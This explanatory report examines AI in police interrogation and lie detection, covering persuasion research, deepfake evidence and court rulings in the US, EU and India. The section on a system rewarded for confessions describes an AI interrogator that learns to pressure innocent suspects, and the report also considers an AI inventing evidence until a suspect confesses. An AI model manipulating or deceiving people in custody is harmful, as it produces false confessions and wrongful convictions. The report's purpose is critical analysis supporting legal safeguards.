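Outside paid experiments, it is hard to get people to listen to persuasive AI for long. Custody removes that obstacle because a suspect cannot close the chat window and leave. Conversations in the experiments with expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. Kassin and colleagues report that North American investigators estimated the average interrogation at 1.6 hours. Interrogations that led to proven false confessions, where the duration is known, averaged 16.3 hours, which is 70 times as long as the experimental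 conversations.

Nobody has measured whether AI becomes more persuasive over a many-hour interrogation. It might run out of good arguments, but the suspect would also get tired. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues cite, people who felt very sleepy had 4.5 times the odds of signing a false confession. An AI could question someone all night, but police can already do that by working in shifts.

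The small effect of personal information in the political experiments is weak evidence about custody, because the models in those experiments had details such as a participant's age and party. A model with the case file might have information about whom the suspect loves, whom they owe money and which hours they cannot account for. The file also gives the model plenty of specific claims to make, and a suspect without a phone cannot check them. The model could also leak details of the crime to an innocent suspect, as police did in the false confessions that Garrett studied.

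Many suspects are also easier to influence than the volunteers were. The political experiments used adults who chose to take part, and the 2025 ones excluded people who failed a writing test. Police question teenagers, people with intellectual disabilities and people in withdrawal from drugs. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. That lead could also be larger with a frightened teenager, who knows very little about evidence or sentencing.

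Other differences would make AI less persuasive. Police interviews are spoken, and reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so the AI would lose its speed advantage. Even at human speed, it would still have matched some of the world's best debaters, and a police force could put a copy in every station. But interrogation takes different skills from debating, and a voice from a laptop may carry less authority than two detectives across a table.

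Suspects also know far more about their own actions than most people know about government policy. Someone who spent the evening at home can compare the machine's claims with what they remember, unless they might have forgotten the alleged act or failed to notice it. Suspects have more to lose, know that the police may want to convict them, and can ask for a lawyer or stay silent.

The persuasive effect might wear off, but if a suspect had already confessed, the police would still have the signed statement. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and a suspect may recover their certainty to a similar extent.

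The legal setting would therefore matter as much as the model. In England and Wales, police must record interviews with suspects and normally allow eight continuous hours of rest in any 24. Children and vulnerable adults should have an "appropriate adult" with them to give advice and help them communicate. Police there would have less opportunity to wear someone down with the same software than police in an American station that allowed questioning to continue through the night.

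### A system rewarded for confessions

A developer could train an AI interrogator to seek confessions directly. Hackenburg and colleagues showed how this might work in 2025 experiments. They trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It also made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a developer would not need a leading laboratory's resources.

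A police contractor could use the same method with recorded interrogations, counting each confession as a success. No such product is publicly known. The danger is that the training data would treat true and false confessions alike. The earlier cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues (2005) shows what could follow. These are its results for 100 guilty and 100 innocent people:

| Tactic | True confessions | False confessions | All confessions | True minus false |
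|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46 | 6 | 52 | 40 |
| Lenient deal | 72 | 14 | 86 | 58 |
| Minimisation | 81 | 18 | 99 | 63 |
| Both | 87 | 43 | 130 | 44 |

A system rewarded for the total number of confessions would learn to use both tactics, although nobody had told it to pressure innocent people. If each false confession cancelled out one true confession, it would learn to use only minimisation, and if each cancelled out ten, it would use neither. But developers can apply such a penalty only if they know which confessions are false, and police records seldom show that.

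*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the English case *R v Jerome Gibson*, in which a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a statement that would obtain "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. In September 2026, the Court of Appeal gave a stark warning about such uses of AI. The officer wanted to influence a judge rather than a suspect, but the case shows how readily an officer might ask a persuasive tool for a result instead of an accurate account.

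### Fabricated recordings and reports

Generative AI can also fabricate evidence. Logan (2025), in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*, expects police to start showing suspects fake videos that place them at the scene, or playing fake recordings of a friend implicating them. No police force is publicly known to have done this in an interrogation.

The false-evidence ploy is old and works without AI. A meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite found that it multiplies the odds of a false confession by 4.3 compared with information-gathering interviews. AI makes the fakes cheaper and more convincing. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), describes a lawsuit in which plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted deepfake videos as real testimony. The judge recognised them as fake, but NCSC calls them primitive and says anyone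 with a cheap subscription can now make a better fake in moments.

Logan argues that deepfakes deserve special treatment because people cannot reliably spot them but think they can, and because many people believe that police are not allowed to lie about evidence. After detectives told Roman Zadorov, a suspect in an Israeli murder case, that the victim's blood was on his clothes, he asked his cellmate whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, said they would not do that. Zadorov confessed, and a court later overturned his conviction.

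In Nash and Wade's quiz experiment, students who saw a fake video were no more likely to sign a confession than those who were only told about one, but nearly twice as many were fully convinced of their guilt. If suspects responded in the same way, banning deepfakes while still allowing police to lie aloud would do little to prevent compliant false confessions, though it could prevent many internalized ones.

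A fake can also do damage after the interrogation because a file, unlike most spoken lies, can later reach a witness, a forensic examiner or a jury. British prosecutors and police are already reviewing cases for this kind of contamination. *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, reports that a Derbyshire officer was under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to create evidential material, and calls this the first known British case of its kind. Wilkins also covers the allegation in *Cop Accused of Using AI to Fake Evidence*. The allegation does not concern an interrogation ploy, but a fake made as a ploy could do similar harm if someone later mistook it for real evidence.

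### American law on police lies

Police in the United States may usually lie to suspects about evidence, which is prohibited in much of the world. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that his cousin had confessed. The Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant but did not by itself make the suspect's confession involuntary. Judges therefore consider all the circumstances, including the length of the interrogation and the suspect's age. As Logan points out, the ruling rested on the assumption that an innocent person would not confess, which later research has undermined.

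Some courts treat fabricated documents more strictly than spoken lies. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), Florida police showed a 19-year-old two false laboratory reports that linked him to the killing of his young niece, and he then confessed. A state appeals court upheld a ruling that excluded the confession. It reasoned that a fake report on official paper differs in kind from a spoken lie, partly because the report could stay in the file and deceive a later court.

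A New Jersey appeals court reached a similar result in *State v. Patton* (2003), where police had recorded an officer pretending to be an eyewitness. That case is the closest older precedent for an AI-generated voice. But the Nevada Supreme Court accepted a confession obtained with a false laboratory report in *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996). Brickey (2026) notes in *Police and AI* that police can still show suspects fake laboratory reports and photographs, so an American suspect's protection against a deepfake may depend on the state.

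Some states give minors more protection than adults. In 2021, Illinois and Oregon passed the first laws against deceiving minors in interrogations, and other states have followed. Under the Illinois law, a minor's confession is presumed inadmissible if police knowingly used deception to get it. That wording should be broad enough to cover deepfakes without mentioning AI, but the law doesn't apply to adults.

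Laws about interrogation may also miss deception elsewhere in custody. In a "Perkins operation", an undercover officer or informant poses as a fellow prisoner to get a suspect to talk, much as Zadorov's cellmate did. *California may restrict undercover police operations targeting youth* (Mihalovich, 2026) reported that a bill to ban such operations against minors had reached California's governor by the end of August.

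Legislators are only beginning to consider AI-made evidence in interrogations. At the end of November 2026, New York lawmakers were weighing new rules on police use of AI (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*). Brickey wants state legislatures to ban AI-made false evidence before police start using it. Logan also wants a ban, and wants the courts to reconsider *Frazier*.

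A narrow ban has the practical advantage that police would know in advance what they could not do, whereas under *Frazier* they may not find out until a judge rules on the confession. It would also be inconsistent, because it would forbid a fake video but allow an officer to describe the same video aloud. Police could object to the ban on those grounds, but the inconsistency is also an argument for banning both, since the quiz experiment suggests that the spoken lie is dangerous too.

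### The case for a machine that asks neutral questions

The features that make an AI interrogator worrying could also make it safer than a human one. A developer can limit it to open questions, withhold the case file from it, and forbid threats, promises and claims about evidence. A detective who has already decided a suspect is guilty may find these limits hard to follow. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, interrogators who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pressed harder, which made even innocent suspects sound defensive.

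In Kambel's study, questions that presumed guilt made people appear defensive even though the interviewers were robots with no suspicions. Using a machine therefore does not make an interview neutral unless the questions are neutral too. Chan and colleagues also showed that a chatbot can plant false memories through misleading questions and comments.

Some evidence from human interviewers suggests that police can use gentler methods and still get results, although they may fear that neutral questioning would produce fewer true confessions. Russano's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Practitioner-Designed Science-Based Interviewing and Interrogation Course* studied 43 American investigators before and after five days of training in research-based methods. The investigators used these methods more after the course, and suspects questioned with them cooperated more, disclosed more and made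 more admissions. This is an association, since cooperative suspects may also be easier to question this way, and more admissions do not prove that the admissions were true.

An AI interrogator could also leave a more complete record than a human one. About 30 American states require police to record custodial interrogations for some or all crimes, but a video does not show what a detective intended or what a supervisor told them to achieve. An AI system's log could include its instructions, the documents it received and every candidate reply. Defence experts could run the same system on innocent role-players to see how many confessed. But a log would not capture what an officer said in the corridor before the session, and a company might try to keep its prompts secret.

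Patience is the most ambiguous of these advantages. An interviewer that never gets frustrated has less reason to raise its voice or take a shortcut, but it also has no reason to stop. Police would need to set a time limit before the session and prevent the software from extending it.

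## Court cases and legal rules

Agencies and vendors seldom publish error rates for their lie detectors. A lawsuit can make them release documents or defend their methods, although many cases are decided on issues other than whether the device works.

### Breyer's suit for the iBorderCtrl documents

De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, describes how Patrick Breyer asked the European Research Executive Agency (REA) for its documents on iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded border interview with a built-in lie detector. REA refused part of the request in January 2019, and Breyer sued. EU law gives the public a right to documents held by EU bodies, but those bodies must withhold a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

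The General Court of the European Union ruled partly in Breyer's favour in case T-158/19 (*Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)*, 15 December 2021). REA had never answered his request for documents about the project's approval. It had also withheld passages that revealed nothing commercially sensitive, such as general discussion of the law and ethics of such technology. The court annulled REA's decision on both points but let it keep the rest secret, including details of the partners' tools and methods.

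The judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money. But they thought people could base that debate on the results that EU-funded projects have to publish. This assumes the published results include the information people need, but iBorderCtrl's final summary gave no error rates.

Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (case C-135/22 P). EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* had welcomed the earlier judgment, but ARTICLE 19's *EU* called the appeal judgment disappointing and criticised the weight the court gave to commercial interests.

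The documents that Breyer obtained were heavily redacted where they discussed the project's risks, including false positives. Neither court decided whether automated lie detection at borders is lawful or whether iBorderCtrl worked, because REA only had to defend withholding information. Its defence shows that the partners in this research project had commercial interests to protect.

### India's ruling on compelled tests

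The Supreme Court of India did rule on the substance in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010). Indian police had been using polygraphs, narcoanalysis (questioning someone under a sedative) and the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, which records the brain's electrical responses to statements about a crime. The court heard appeals from several people who objected to taking the tests, and held that compelling anyone to take them violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

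The court faced the difficult question of whether a pulse or brainwave reading counts as testimony or, as the government's side could argue, is no different from a fingerprint. Indian police may take a suspect's fingerprints by force because a fingerprint exists whatever the suspect knows or wants to say. The court treated pulse and brainwave readings differently because these tests use the body's reactions to find out what a person knows. Someone who reacts to a picture of the murder weapon has conveyed something about their knowledge, even without speaking.

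According to Slaw's *India's Supreme Court Rules Against Involuntary Tests* (2010), the court also found that compulsory testing violated "substantive due process", which protects personal liberty. The judges doubted that the tests were reliable, but the ban on compulsion would apply even to a brain scan that never made a mistake.

People in India can still volunteer for a test. Under guidelines from the National Human Rights Commission, they must have access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate, and an independent agency must record the test. Courts can't admit the result even then, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. But if a voluntary test leads police to a hidden weapon, for example, a court can admit the weapon. Police therefore have a reason to seek consent, and someone in custody may not give it freely.

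The strongest practical objection was that police who couldn't use these tests might beat suspects instead. A member of India's upper house asked the government about this in August 2010 (Rajya Sabha, 2010). The court had already rejected the argument as circular because it justifies one improper method by the threat of another.

Some police continued to propose compulsory tests. In *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), the Supreme Court set aside a High Court order that had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on all the accused in a missing-person case. The Court added that a conviction cannot rest solely on the report of a voluntary test.

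### What American courts do with a failed test

American courts have mostly asked whether lie detectors are reliable enough for a jury. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded a blood-pressure test that supposedly showed a murder defendant was telling the truth. The court held that a scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have also considered whether anyone has tested the technique and how often it is wrong.

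*United States v. Scheffer* (1998) concerned an airman whose urine contained methamphetamine. He said he had not knowingly taken the drug, and a military polygraph examiner found no deception. The Supreme Court upheld a rule that kept all polygraph evidence out of military trials, noting that there was no consensus on its reliability. Justice Stevens dissented and pointed out that the government relied on the polygraph to vet staff. The government could answer that vetting officers can treat a result as a lead and investigate further, while a jury must reach a verdict. That argument does not apply when an agency rejects someone based only on the polygraph result.

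Many states exclude polygraph results altogether, some admit them if both sides agreed before the test, and New Mexico admits them under certain conditions. Courts have also excluded results from newer devices. In *Smith v. State* (1976), a Maryland appeals court upheld the exclusion of a voice stress test because it saw no important difference between the test and a polygraph. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a brain scan that a psychologist accused of fraud had offered in his defence. Nobody knew the scan's error rate outside the laboratory, and the expert could not say which of the psychologist's answers were true.

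Judges rely on the same studies as everyone else, so these rulings are not independent evidence about accuracy. Some judges also exclude lie detector evidence because they want jurors to decide for themselves whom to believe.

Excluding polygraph results from trial protects a suspect much less during questioning than it does before a jury. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), a soldier accused of rape agreed to a polygraph examination after consulting lawyers. Afterwards, the examiner told him there had been some deceit and asked if he could explain it. The soldier then admitted having sex with the woman but said she had consented. The Supreme Court held that the examiner did not have to repeat the warnings about his rights to silence and a lawyer before asking. An American court can therefore exclude a test result and admit the statement that the result helped to produce. A device that impresses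 suspects remains useful to police even if no court would accept its readings.

### Job applicants and AI video interviews

Employment law is stricter. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analysers, but exempts government employers. Massachusetts goes further. Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) explains that the state prohibits requiring or administering a lie detector test as a condition of employment, and requires job applications to include a notice saying so.

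Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy company CVS in about January 2021. CVS had him record a video interview through the hiring platform HireVue. New England Biz Law Update (2024) reports that applicants answered questions, including one about integrity. Baker did not get the job. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, he alleged that the interview was a lie detector test, that CVS had not given him the required notice, and that he would not have taken part if he had known.

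CVS argued that applicants could not sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no injury. Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the notice claim in 2024. The law firm ArentFox Schiff quotes her reasoning that a notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically", even though it would not have identified the interview as a lie detector test. The case settled that July, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). No court therefore established what the software measured or how CVS used the results.

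The same lawyers filed two more class actions within two months, and by May 2025 the law firm Morgan Lewis reported that such suits were increasing. Most of the new suits seem to be about paperwork. A Massachusetts judge dismissed the claims in one group of cases because the employers had never used lie detectors and the applicants had never taken a test.

A later ruling addressed the technology more directly. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* describes a suit in which an applicant named Saint Cyr also argued that a HireVue interview, this time for JPMorgan, was a lie detector test. Judge Brian Murphy dismissed that claim because the complaint showed only that such interviews "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose", and did not plausibly allege that JPMorgan used this one to detect deception. He let the claim about the missing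 notice proceed.

Under this reading, an employer breaks the law by using a video tool to catch liars, even if the tool doesn't work, but not by using the same video to judge communication skills. This distinction is sensible in one respect, since almost any interview reveals something about honesty. But an applicant rarely knows how an employer uses a score, and may need the company's internal documents to make an allegation strong enough to reach the stage of a lawsuit where they could obtain those documents. The Massachusetts statute also lets police use lie detectors in criminal investigations where other law allows it.

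### Lie detectors under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices and imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. AI systems meant for use as "polygraphs or similar tools" are high-risk in policing and in migration, asylum and border control, including when a contractor uses them for the authorities. Their providers must assess risks, test and document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

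The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. That wording does not clearly exclude a tool with a disclosed accuracy of 65%. A regulator could still decide that 65% is not appropriate when the result affects whether someone is detained or refused entry.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the categories broadly. They count voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and the analysis of micro-expressions or speech as similar to polygraphs. Further examples appear in the guidelines and in the Commission's online guide:

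| What the AI system does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Reads micro-expressions or pupils while a suspect answers questions | High-risk, as a lie detector |
| Gives a border guard a credibility indicator during an interview | High-risk, as a lie detector |
| Judges a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements | High-risk, because it evaluates evidence |
| Transcribes a police interview and flags changes in tone, without judging truthfulness | Not a lie detector, but possibly emotion recognition |
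| Highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum seeker's statements | Exempt, unless it labels them as credibility concerns |
| Writes a neutral summary of a border interview | Not a lie detector |

The third row matters for text classifiers and LLMs, which need no sensors and do not look like polygraphs. The Commission also says that adding a human decision-maker does not change a system's category. For border tools, it says this is because people may rely too heavily on the output. That fits the experiments in which people showed little skill in deciding when to overrule a lie detector.

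The fourth row leaves more room for evasion. A developer could sell software that displays changes in a suspect's tone and leave the officer to decide whether the suspect is lying. TNO drew a similar distinction when it said its border tool, MMCAT, detected behaviour, not lies. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider defines, so regulators would need to compare the label with the advertising and officer training.

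The draft's examples classify summarising software by its purpose, not by how often its summaries are wrong, so software that distorts a traveller's account could still fall outside the high-risk rules.

A tool classed as high-risk under the Act is still unlawful if national law forbids it. German courts, for example, have long treated polygraph results as unsuitable evidence in criminal trials. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European intelligence service could vet its staff with an AI polygraph without following these rules. Because the Act regulates only AI, it does not cover a traditional polygraph that an examiner scores by hand.

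### The bans on emotion recognition and manipulation

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. The final AI Act bans it only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as the law firm Freshfields notes. An employer who uses emotion recognition on job applicants therefore faces more legal risk under the ban than a police officer who uses it on suspects.

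The Commission's draft distinguishes lie detectors from emotion recognition because lie detectors infer deception rather than a feeling. Under the draft, a system can do both, for example when it uses fear as a sign of lying. In policing, this overlap leads to a further high-risk classification, which according to the draft requires an assessment by an outside body, but not to a ban.

Other bans could occasionally apply. A border tool said to predict criminal intent from gaze or speech might count as prohibited crime prediction, and one that builds a general trustworthiness score over time might count as social scoring. But the draft says a behaviour-reading tool does not break the ban on exploiting vulnerable people merely because it misinterprets stress or cultural differences. Such a mistake may affect how officials assess the evidence without distorting the person's behaviour.

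The ban on manipulation is more relevant to AI that conducts interrogations. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban, which covers AI that uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

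An AI interrogator that invented evidence until an innocent suspect confessed would seem to meet every part of this test. The suspect would have made a decision because of a lie, and a false confession can lead to years in prison. Proving that the lie caused the confession would be harder, because a court would have to decide whether the suspect would have confessed anyway. A model that persuaded suspects using accurate facts would probably not meet the test, even if it was very effective.

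It is less clear whether the ban covers an officer who falsely tells a suspect that the computer has caught them lying, because the officer is doing the deceiving and the AI may have produced only a meaningless score. No court appears to have ruled on this, or on a deepfake shown in an interrogation. Courts would have to decide such cases under the law on police deception.

### When the European rules apply

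The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for policing and migration were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

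| Date | What applies to lie detectors and AI interviewers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulative AI and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for policing, migration, asylum and border control |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The second date comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The third comes from datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* and applies to systems on the market before the high-risk rules begin.

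The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had produced only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026. The delay is easier to justify to companies that do not yet know how to comply than to travellers and suspects, who could meanwhile face an AI lie detector without the Act's high-risk safeguards.

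From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The amendment's reasons for extending the list of bans do not mention lie detection.

Until the high-risk rules begin, other laws still apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Police investigations fall under separate data protection rules, which allow biometric data to be used to identify someone only when strictly necessary. A police force might struggle to show that a test with an unknown error rate meets such a standard.

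### Silence, fair trial, privacy and ill-treatment

International law protects an accused person from being compelled to testify or confess. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that this right protects the will to remain silent but does not cover material that exists independently of that will, such as blood or breath. Lie detectors are hard to classify under this distinction. The US Supreme Court had already noted the difficulty in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), which allowed police to take a driver's blood by force. It remarked that a lie detector test measures the body but may really be a way to obtain testimony. India's Supreme Court adopted a similar view in 2010.

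New sensors add urgency to the question of whether the law protects only speech. A suspect can refuse to wear a polygraph's straps and cuffs, but a camera that measures pulse or pupils could record someone who says nothing. The concealed information test needs no spoken answers, because it measures reactions to details of the crime. If the law protects only speech, investigators could use such a test on a suspect who has chosen to be silent.

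The right to a fair trial includes a real opportunity to challenge the evidence. To challenge a lie detector's result, a defendant needs its error rate, its threshold and probably the software itself, which the vendor may want to keep secret. Breyer lost much of his case because he was asking as a member of the public. A defendant whose freedom depends on a score has a much stronger claim to see how it was produced, but would have to win that argument in each case. The claim is weaker if police use the score only to decide whom to question, because the score may never appear in the case file.

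Travellers differ from suspects because nobody has accused them of a crime. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the European Commission's guide to the Act's rules in this area, lists their rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, international protection and good administration.

The ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment has no exceptions. A short, voluntary test would rarely come close to breaching it, but a device used to keep a sleepless teenager answering questions all night might, together with the rest of the interrogation, contribute to a breach. India's Supreme Court went further, treating forced intrusion into a person's mental processes as an affront to dignity in itself.

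The Méndez Principles, the 2021 guidance on interviewing without coercion, explain how to apply these rights in practice. The six principles cover the scientific, legal and ethical foundations of interviewing, its practice, the needs of vulnerable people, training, accountability, and implementation by states. They call for investigative interviewing that starts from a presumption of innocence. Safeguards such as access to a lawyer and a full record of the interview are part of the method because they also make the information more reliable.

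The principles could allow AI that transcribes an interview or plays a suspect in training, but it is hard to see how they could allow interviewers to use a score to break down denials. They are not a treaty, so a suspect cannot sue under them, and their influence depends on governments, police forces and courts choosing to adopt them.

### Ban or regulate?

Supporters of regulated use can point out that the evidence differs between tools. EyeDetect did far better in its developers' experiments than voice stress analysis did in independent ones, and a ban on all such tools might end research before anyone had properly tested the better ones. Regulation can require error rates, logs and independent trials, which the iBorderCtrl pilots lacked. It can also limit what a test is used for. England and Wales, for example, require some sex offenders released on licence to take polygraph tests, but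 prosecutors cannot use the results, or what an offender says during the test, as evidence in a criminal trial against the offender. Supervisors can act on what they learn, and an admission can reveal a risk to a child that no other check had found.

Another argument against a ban is practical. Vendors could avoid it by renaming their products, as the Massachusetts cases and the MMCAT dispute suggest. A ban limited to AI would also still allow the hand-scored polygraph, so police might return to an older device with many of the same faults and fewer records of how they used it.

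The case for a ban is strongest in interrogations, because accuracy standards do not address the main danger there. If a suspect believes the machine, a false result can frighten them into confessing, and police can misreport a correct one. Stating the error rate in the instructions does not help a suspect who never sees them. To judge a tool, a regulator would also need data on real liars and truthful people, which agencies seldom have. Under the present European timetable, the public would bear the risk while the regulator waited.

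At borders, the case for a ban depends more on how few travellers lie. Because liars are rare, even a fairly accurate tool flags mostly honest people, and human review has not been shown to correct this. Supporters of regulation could reply that the burden on those people is small, which is true if a flag leads only to a second look at a passport, but much less so if it affects an asylum claim.

The two positions are closer than they appear, since a regulator could allow trials with volunteers but bar the results from affecting real decisions until the system passed an independent test. Such a rule would have let iBorderCtrl's developers continue their research but required them to measure the error rate before asking anyone to change the law. Petra Molnar, a lawyer who studies migration technology, called for stricter governance of border experiments after the 2021 Breyer judgment. For interrogations,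 the rule would also need to forbid officers from showing or describing a score to a suspect, because the suspect comes under pressure as soon as they hear the result.
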